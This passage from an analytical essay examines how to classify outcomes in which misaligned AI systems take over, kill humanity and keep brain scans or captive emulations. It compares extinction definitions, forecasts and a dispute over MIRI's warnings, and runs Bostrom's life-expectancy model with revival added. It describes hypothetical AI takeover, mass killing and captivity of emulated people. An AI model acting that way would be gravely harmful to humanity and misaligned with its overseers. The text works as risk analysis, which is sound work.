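| The AI will certainly revive one person in ten, credence 0.5 that revival is survival | 400 million | 50% |
| Each of 8 billion people has a separate 5% chance of surviving | 400 million | Practically zero |

In the last situation, the number of survivors would almost certainly be within 100,000 of 400 million. Someone who hears only the average will probably imagine something like this and be very wrong about the archive.

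Waiting can show us whether the AI revives everyone, but not whether the revived Ruth is the original. If the AI does revive everyone, the chance that nobody survived falls from 95% to 50%. It then stays there, because the revived people will say they are the originals whichever theory is true.

It is therefore better to report the two numbers separately than to publish their product. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, warn that putting numbers on subjective judgments can create a false sense of certainty. They also leave open whether we can treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, and we might ask the same about metaphysics. A forecaster with a good record can perhaps defend a 0.1 chance of revival, but nobody has such a record on questions of personal identity.

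Someone deciding how much effort to spend on protecting the disks might still reasonably care about the average, since an expected 400 million people saved is a lot. Credence in Parfit's view is harder to include, because if he is right, we shouldn't be counting survivors.

### Choosing an answer by its purpose

A biologist listing living species needs only the species column. Someone describing what the AI did to its victims needs the columns about persons, and should add that it killed people without their consent, even if it later revived them. A rescuer mostly needs facts that aren't in the table, such as which emulations are running and how the AI treats them.

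Someone deciding how hard we should try to prevent a takeover may want to use the last column, but only if losing humanity's future is part of what makes extinction bad, which people disagree about.

*Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) separates Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Two people might agree that it would be bad if a pandemic wiped out humanity, but one is thinking of the suffering and the roughly eight billion lives cut short, while the other is also thinking of all the people who would then never exist. Torres quotes Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years.

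In Torres's terms, the first person holds an equivalence view, on which extinction is exactly as bad as the process of Going Extinct. The second holds a further-loss view, on which Being Extinct is also bad. Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than humanity continuing to exist, though most agree that killing people to bring it about would be terrible.

Torres explains the difference by imagining a catastrophe that kills more and more people. Everyone agrees that things get worse as the deaths mount. The equivalence theorist thinks the badness levels off when the last person dies, the further-loss theorist thinks it jumps at that point, and the pro-extinctionist thinks things then start to improve.

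### What an archive changes for each position

For the equivalence theorist, the sealed archive doesn't make the AI's killing of eight billion people any less bad. It couldn't even have comforted the victims in the race ending, most of whom died within hours without knowing that robots would scan them. Revival could matter a great deal, but only if the revived people are the ones who died, since it would then give them back some of the life they lost. If they are new people, the original deaths are just as bad. Any suffering the AI causes by running the scans counts against it in either case.

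For the further-loss theorist, an archive with a chance of revival splits the further loss into two parts. In the earlier example, where 15% of the future's expected value remained after the takeover, 85% of the further loss comes with the last death and the other 15% only if the chance of revival disappears, perhaps because the AI erases the files. Whether the revived people are the originals hardly matters here compared with whether they can have descendants. Eight billion people are one in 62,500 of Sagan's 500 trillion, so reviving everyone once and letting them die out would recover very little of what he had in mind.

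Some other losses don't depend on numbers. The philosopher Günther Anders thought extinction would inflict a "second death" on everyone who had ever lived, because nobody would be left to remember them. The sealed archive holds an enormous number of memories of the dead, but nobody is recalling them. If one person woke for an hour, they could at least remember someone they had lost.

Pro-extinctionists have reason to worry about the archive. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He would accept our extinction if people chose to stop having children, but not if somebody killed them. He could therefore condemn the takeover and still hope that nobody ever runs the scans. But his argument seems to depend on whether the emulation is a new person, whom running the file would bring into existence. If she is Ruth, running it continues a life that had already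 begun, and Benatar would need a further reason to object.

Torres also counts people who want digital beings to replace our species as pro-extinctionists. They might welcome the million who govern themselves as a next step, at least if nobody had died to make room for them, whereas Benatar would see a million people who could go on creating more. Torres argues that the statement "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless unless the speaker explains what they mean by extinction and what they think is bad about it.

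### Separating the facts from the ethics

Cremer and Kemp would keep disagreements like these out of the basic definitions. They complain that the usual definitions of existential risk combine a prediction about what will happen with a view about which futures are worth having. For example, Ord wants humanity to reach safety first and then spend a long time reflecting on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't identify threats to our potential without some idea of what it is, so we have to choose values at the start. Readers may not notice that choice if the definition doesn't mention it.

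They suggest dividing the subject into four parts. Two would be largely scientific, covering the causes of global catastrophes and the probability of human extinction. The other two would be ethical, covering whether extinction would be bad and which kinds of society and future are worth wanting. People who disagree completely about the ethics could still work together on the probabilities. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) takes roughly this approach, reviewing the possible causes and likelihood of human extinction and treating existential risk as a related but separate idea.

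The division suits an archive quite well. We can say how many humans are alive, how many emulations are running and who controls them without deciding whether any of it is bad. Whether humanity has lost most of its future belongs on the ethical side. But whether Ruth survived is a metaphysical question with no obvious place in any of the four parts, so it needs a separate finding.

One might reply that leaving out the badness is artificial, because nobody would study these outcomes if they weren't so bad. Greaves makes a similar point. She isn't convinced that a definition free of value judgments would help scientists or people who disagree about values. She would keep "existential catastrophe" as an evaluative term and have researchers analyze particular events in more neutral language. In practice, this is close to what Cremer and Kemp want.

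Complete neutrality isn't possible. A biologist has no reason to mention a disk full of brain scans, and we mention it because we think somebody's life might depend on it. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis always involves some values, and ask researchers to state their assumptions.

### A short statement and the case for one word

It is usually better to report several findings than to choose between "extinct", "disempowered" and "survived". For the archive with a chance of revival, a statement might read:

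> The human species is extinct. AI systems killed everyone and kept scans of eight billion people. No scan is running, and only the AI systems can decide whether to run one. Philosophers disagree about whether revived people would be the people who died. Humanity has lost most of its future unless a good revival is likely.

The first sentence would stay the same for the million under AI control, but the second and third would have to change because these emulated people are alive and the AI holds them captive.

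The obvious objection is that people need one word. A headline has no room for a paragraph, a survey question often allows only yes or no, and many readers will remember only the first thing they read. These constraints matter because a classification that nobody can repeat from memory is not much use.

Writing the statement so that its first sentence can stand alone partly answers the objection. If only one word fits, "extinct" is the best choice for the first five cases. Torres says most people take human extinction to mean that *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever, so "extinct" would mislead them less than "survived" or "disempowered." It is uncertain whether humans are gone forever if the AI might rebuild human bodies, but a reader who believes that humans are gone has understood the main fact.

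A more technical term wouldn't necessarily be clearer. In the 2023 article, an AI that kills everyone causes terminal extinction even though it is a successor. In the Daily Nous discussion, "terminal" extinction also requires that we leave no successors, so the same AI doesn't cause it. Even a term that one philosopher chose for precision has been defined in two ways, so a newspaper can hardly expect its readers to know which meaning it intends.

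The labels also overlap. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* presents such categories as intersecting circles, with example scenarios in the different regions. The case of the million under AI control belongs in several circles, so any single label would describe it incompletely.

Using one word does the most harm when emulated people are alive, because "extinct" gives a rescuer no reason to hurry. In such cases, even a headline should include a few more words, such as "Humans extinct, a million emulations held captive."

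## Applying the classification to extinction forecasts and warnings

A probability of human extinction is hard to interpret without knowing which outcomes the forecaster counts as extinction, and few forecasters mention brain scans. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, does mention them in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He guesses that if misaligned AI systems take over, about 50% of people now alive will die in expectation, and the chance of literal human extinction is about 25%. His footnotes define "death" and "extinction", and those definitions determine how an archive affects both figures.

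### Greenblatt's definitions

Greenblatt counts scanning and emulating people without their consent as killing them, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. People who came to hate their lives as emulations would therefore count as dead. People would also count as dead if the AI changed them beyond recognition without their informed consent, for example by rewiring their brains so that they approve of having been scanned.

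Greenblatt defines extinction as every human in the universe being dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. It isn't extinction if people make an informed decision to stop existing or to become something inhuman. Greenblatt also disregards any humans the AI might later create who aren't derived from people alive today.

These rules avoid the dispute over personal identity by relying on what the victims would accept. If Ruth would, on reflection, accept her life as an emulation, she counts as alive, while a neighbor who would reject the same treatment counts as dead. This is odd as metaphysics, and it can also misclassify victims by their own standards. Someone who thinks uploading is death might still be happy for a copy to live on, and Greenblatt would have to count that person as alive. Still, the rules are a sensible compromise for forecasting deaths because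 they distinguish rescuing people from abducting them.

The results for the six cases are less intuitive. Extinction requires everyone to be dead, so a single contented emulation is enough to prevent it. If the AI runs eight billion people for an hour per century, somebody would presumably accept that on reflection, and humanity would not be extinct even if nearly everyone else counted as dead. The same reasoning applies to the million under AI control. The million who govern themselves would more easily count as survivors, and if they held an appreciable share of all power, Greenblatt wouldn't call it a takeover. The sealed archive counts as extinction because the AI never emulates anyone.

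The archive with a chance of revival is harder to classify. Suppose the AI kills everyone in 2030 and revives them in 2500, to their satisfaction. The 300 years end in 2330, while everyone is in storage, and Greenblatt's definition doesn't specify whether people who will later approve of their revival count as dead at that point.

### What it would cost an AI to keep people

Greenblatt's 25% is the sum of several risks. Industrial expansion, which might involve boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart, contributes a 15% chance of extinction. The takeover itself contributes 5%, because killing people may help the AI win or stay in power. Another 4% comes from AI systems that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them. In the 75% of takeovers without extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings expected deaths across all takeovers to roughly half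 of people.

The risk from industrial expansion would be much higher if keeping people alive took the AI a lot of time or resources. Greenblatt thinks it would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually obtain. Keeping people only as emulations might use about a trillionth. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar estimate in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that we spend far more than that on many things we barely care about.

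An AI might make such a small sacrifice because its training left it caring about humans a little. It might also do so because someone else would reward it, such as aliens it met later who might want humans to exist. More speculatively, it might engage in "acausal" trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want because each can predict the other's reasoning. Or it might suspect that it is in a simulation whose owners are testing how it treats the people it has defeated.

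Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough. Together, these imply a roughly 70% chance that the motivation exists and suffices. It might not suffice if the AI were so impatient that it rejected even a month's delay, or if several AI systems were racing one another and any that slowed down would fall behind. An AI might also never get around to acting on it, as people and organizations often neglect tiny priorities.

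Scanning people takes fewer resources than keeping them alive, so an AI willing to devote only a trillionth of its resources to humans might scan them, while one willing to devote a billionth could keep them in their bodies. But both amounts are practically nothing to an AI that controls galaxies. One commenter in the MIRI dispute described below argued that an AI that cared enough to save brain scans would probably also care enough to save living people, especially if those people strongly preferred that. If so, few takeovers would leave only scans, and how we classify them would have little effect on the forecast.

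### A reply that expects more deaths

One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little about humans at no more than 10–15%, and attributed most of that chance to possible dealings with aliens. If an attempt at alignment failed but left the AI with some concern for humans, this reader expected the AI to create crude simulated people who praise it all day, much like the creatures bred in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

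Another reply estimated about 89% expected fatalities given takeover. It mainly argues that death tolls would be either very low or nearly total. Humans would fight back once they saw the oceans about to boil, so the AI would either lose or have to kill nearly everyone. Hospitals, armies and power grids limit the damage from a disaster until they fail, and then deaths rise steeply. The reply compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, those that do kill often kill everyone on board, and only a narrow range of speeds and angles kills about half. It also warns against assuming that a rogue AI would weigh the downsides of its actions rationally, since present-day systems tend to misbehave erratically.

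The reply assigns 29% to outcomes in which nearly everyone dies, 8% to intermediate death tolls, and 63% to a superintelligence that kills less than 1% of people. The 89% seems to come from the first two figures alone. If the intermediate outcomes kill half of humanity on average, the expected share of people killed is (29 + 4) / 37, or 89%. On that reading, the average excludes takeovers that kill hardly anyone. Greenblatt would include them, so part of the gap between 50% and 89% may come from different definitions of takeover.

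The 29% also combines outright extinction with outcomes in which the AI keeps a tiny fraction of humanity in "zoo-like conditions". Our case of the archive and captives would therefore fall into the same group as the sealed archive. This hardly matters for estimating deaths, because ten thousand survivors out of eight billion don't change the percentage. But nobody could work out the probability of species extinction from the 29%.

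### The wording of surveys and forecasts

Most people see extinction odds without being told how the outcome was defined. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026 that followed a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. Millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or far higher. Some of the best-known figures of this kind come from questions that define the bad outcome quite differently.

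*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. It asked AI researchers for the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version of the question covered only outcomes caused by a failure to control AI. The median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the version, and between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. The ten thousand captives would count under this wording if their captivity is permanent. So would nearly everything else in our six cases, so the existence of an archive makes almost no difference to whether an outcome counts. The figures don't show how many respondents were thinking of a world without people and how many of a world where people are powerless.

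In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave one probability for extinction and another for a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction meant "human population <5000". According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median domain expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record on short-term questions) gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, Grace and colleagues cite medians of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

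Under a threshold of 5,000, unlike a strict count of living members, humanity can be extinct for the tournament's purposes while some humans are still alive. Ten thousand captives would be above the threshold, but if the AI kept only four thousand, humanity would count as extinct. The short wording also doesn't specify whether emulations are part of the "human population". If they are, a million of them would be above the threshold, as would the roughly 9,100 running at any moment in the hour-per-century case.

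The question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), on the forecasting website Metaculus, leaves much less room for argument. It defines humans as biological creatures who descend through live births from the humans of about the year 2000, or who could have viable offspring with them. It excludes "AIs, ems, genetically engineered beings of a different species", where "ems" means emulations. A commenter on a prediction market that borrowed this definition noticed that if everyone were uploaded, the people who had bet on extinction would win and could still collect their money.

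Under the part about offspring, humanity would not be extinct if the AI built new human bodies for the archived minds and those people were alive in 2100, even after decades without a living human. The creatures in the race ending might also qualify if they could still have children with an ordinary human.

Applied to the six cases, the four definitions give the following answers.

| Case | Greenblatt: extinction | Grace and colleagues: extinction or severe disempowerment | Tournament: population under 5,000 | Metaculus: extinction |
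|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed archive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Archive with a chance of revival | Yes, unless some revived people accept it | Yes, unless revival restores humanity | Yes, until revival | Yes, unless new human bodies exist by 2100 |
| 3. One hour per century | Only if everyone would object | Yes | Depends on whether emulations count | Yes |
| 4. A million under AI control | Only if everyone would object | Yes | Depends on whether emulations count | Yes |
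| 5. A million governing themselves | No, if anyone would accept it | Yes, if only the biological species counts | Depends on whether emulations count | Yes |
| 6. Archive and captives | No | Yes, if the captivity is permanent | No | No |

In October 2025, the Metaculus forecast for extinction before 2100 was 1%, based on about 1,800 forecasters. On the same site, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) stood at 2%, where AGI means AI that matches humans at most mental work. A related question, on whether AI would push the population below 5,000 by 2100, also stood at 2%. This forecast can be higher than the 1% forecast for extinction without contradicting it, because it also covers outcomes with a few thousand survivors. But differences of a percentage point may mean nothing, because different and much smaller groups answered the two AI questions, and nobody can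 reward a correct forecast of extinction.

### One set of beliefs, several extinction figures

The definition of survival can change a forecaster's probability of extinction even when their beliefs about what an AI will do stay the same. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 40% of AI takeovers would leave living humans, 30% would leave only brain scans, and 30% would leave neither. The probability of extinction given takeover is 60% if only living humans count as survivors, and 30% if stored scans count too.

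The reported figure changes under other rules. Suppose the AI runs emulations in a third of the takeovers that leave only scans. A forecaster who counts running emulations, but not idle files, as human survival would then report a 50% chance of extinction. Suppose also that the humans are permanent captives in half of the takeovers that leave living humans. The same forecaster could then answer the AI Impacts question with 80%, adding the 20% with captives to the 60% without living humans.

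One person could truthfully give 30%, 50%, 60% or 80%, depending on the definition. Two people who agreed about what was likely to happen could appear to disagree because one answered 30% and the other 60%, and a journalist who averaged their answers would get 45%, which matches neither definition.

The possible error is at most the probability of a takeover that leaves only scans. If that is 1%, forecasters can ignore archives without much harm. If storage is about as likely as not, as Bensinger roughly thinks, counting scans as survival could halve a forecast of extinction. Forecasters could easily prevent this confusion by publishing the split, such as "40% living humans, 30% scans only, 30% nothing", so that readers can apply whichever definition they prefer.

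### The dispute over "AI will kill everyone"

In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it wanted policymakers to understand that building misaligned AI systems smarter than humans would kill everyone, including their own children. Greenblatt objected in the comments that he thought a takeover had a substantial chance of killing at least a billion people, but that the death of literally everyone was less than 50% likely. He also doubted that MIRI's leaders believed the literal claim, because they had sometimes mentioned that an AI might store people's brains and sell them to aliens.

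Gretta Duleba, who wrote the strategy, replied that audiences would hardly be reassured to hear that aliens might buy their brain scans. She also thought it implausible that AI systems would keep humans physically alive. Her colleague Bensinger agreed and said the second point was the important one. If people at MIRI expected an AI to leave even a few humans "biologically alive (as opposed to information-theoretically revivable)", he didn't think they would be comfortable saying that AI was going to kill everyone. On his view, the warning would still be true if the AI kept only brain scans, but not if it kept some people alive.

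Kaj Sotala thought that if the survivors were brain scans to which an AI might do arbitrary cruelties, most reasonable people would equate that with "everyone will be killed (or worse)" and consider the distinction a quibble. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, disagreed. He would be comfortable leaving out tortured emulations, but he said Greenblatt was describing a different outcome, in which humans get a solar system or two and live decent lives. Greenblatt confirmed this but stressed that horrible violence was also reasonably likely. Bensinger added that the words "or worse" turn the warning into a different claim.

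Another participant suggested that Sotala and Habryka were answering different questions, since Sotala was predicting how an ordinary person would react and Habryka was judging whether the difference matters. Others said that MIRI's side tended to picture brain states on a hard drive when it said an AI might not kill literally everyone, while its critics pictured most of humanity living fairly normal lives under AI surveillance. One commenter expected ordinary people to find the hard drive much more alarming. Another argued that if humanity loses all but about one part in 10²³ of its resources, it has lost practically everything in either scenario.

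Soares had faced the same complaint under his own post. One commenter compared false claims of certain death to climate activists' claims that missing an emissions target will soon kill everybody. Many people care more about whether their families will die than about distant galaxies, so an exaggerated warning could mislead them about what they care about most. Soares replied that "exotic afterlives" such as restoration by aliens were at least plausible, but he saw no need to mention them whenever he warned of death. Most people say they believe in an afterlife, yet they warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding that death may not be the end.

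I think Soares is right about the sealed archive and about archives with a remote chance of revival. If files on disks are not people, the AI has killed everyone, and a warning doesn't have to list everything the AI might keep. His comparison is weaker where revival is likely or emulations are running, because the AI that killed everyone would also control the afterlife, and anyone who woke up there would need help. If a warning covers the case of the million under AI control, it should mention them. The comparison also doesn't justify ignoring living survivors, which is consistent with Bensinger's own standard.

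The participants could also have settled part of the dispute by defining "kill". Another commenter on Soares's post gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, later revised to about 20%. This commenter did not count preserving everyone's brains and reviving people later as killing. Greenblatt's rule in the 2025 notes is stricter, because the revival would also have to be something the person could accept.

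### Life expectancy and the chance of revival

Archives can also affect arguments about how much risk is worth taking. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live about 1,400 years.

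In the simplest version of his model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The inequality holds for any x below about 97%. It only compares averages, so it doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable. People may reasonably refuse to accept a near-certain early death for a small chance of a very long life.

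Bostrom deliberately sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, including simulations and digital minds with moral status. He also leaves out mind uploading, noting that it could make lives much longer still. But if we let an AI keep scans of its victims, the calculation changes dramatically. Let s be the probability that a victim of the takeover is later revived for an equally long and good life. The condition becomes

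(1 − x) × 1,400 + x × s × 1,400 > 40

If s is 1%, launching raises life expectancy for any risk x up to about 98%, and if s is 2%, up to about 99%. Once s is above 40/1,400, or about 2.9%, launching raises life expectancy even if x is 100%, meaning that the superintelligence is certain to kill everyone.

A chance of 2.9% is not hard to reach on paper, since the earlier example, with a credence of 0.5 in the psychological view and a 0.1 chance of revival, puts s at 5%. On the biological view, s is zero for emulations and the limit returns to 97%. The view of personal identity can therefore determine whether certain death counts as a good bet here, although it hardly affects how much of humanity's future a takeover destroys.

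I take this as a reason to distrust the calculation. One weakness is that it values a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom considers a discount rate of 3% a year in later versions of his model. If we apply that rate to the simple version, with a constant risk of death on each path, 40 expected years are worth about 18 and 1,400 are worth about 33. Launching then raises discounted life expectancy only if the risk is below about 44%. For launching to raise it at every level of risk, s would have to exceed 56%, even if revival came immediately. If revival took several centuries, the revived life would be worth almost nothing at this discount rate.

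The calculation also assumes that revived people have good lives. An AI that killed everyone might run them for experiments, or for an hour per century. Without discounting, the highest risk that passed the test would fall from 97% to about 65% if half of the victims instead faced 1,400 years as bad as ordinary life is good.

The model leaves out future generations. Bostrom warned when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online that he had set aside the analysis of existential risk and that other important factors would need to be taken into account. In a reply to a critic, he wrote that he would not endorse the paper's focus on existing people all things considered, though it might be one part of a more plausible view. A takeover followed by the revival of eight billion people could pass the life-expectancy test and still destroy nearly all of humanity's future.

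Besides launching now or never, Bostrom's fuller models allow for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. With a high initial risk and fairly slow progress, the best delay can be several years or more. The possibility that an AI might revive the dead would weaken the case for such a delay, but people who die while waiting might also be revived. If doctors preserved the brains of dying people, and each person had a 5% chance of being revived by other means and living another 1,400 years, never launching would give people an expected 110 years of life instead of 40. If no one could be revived after a takeover, launching would then raise life expectancy only if the risk were below about 92%.
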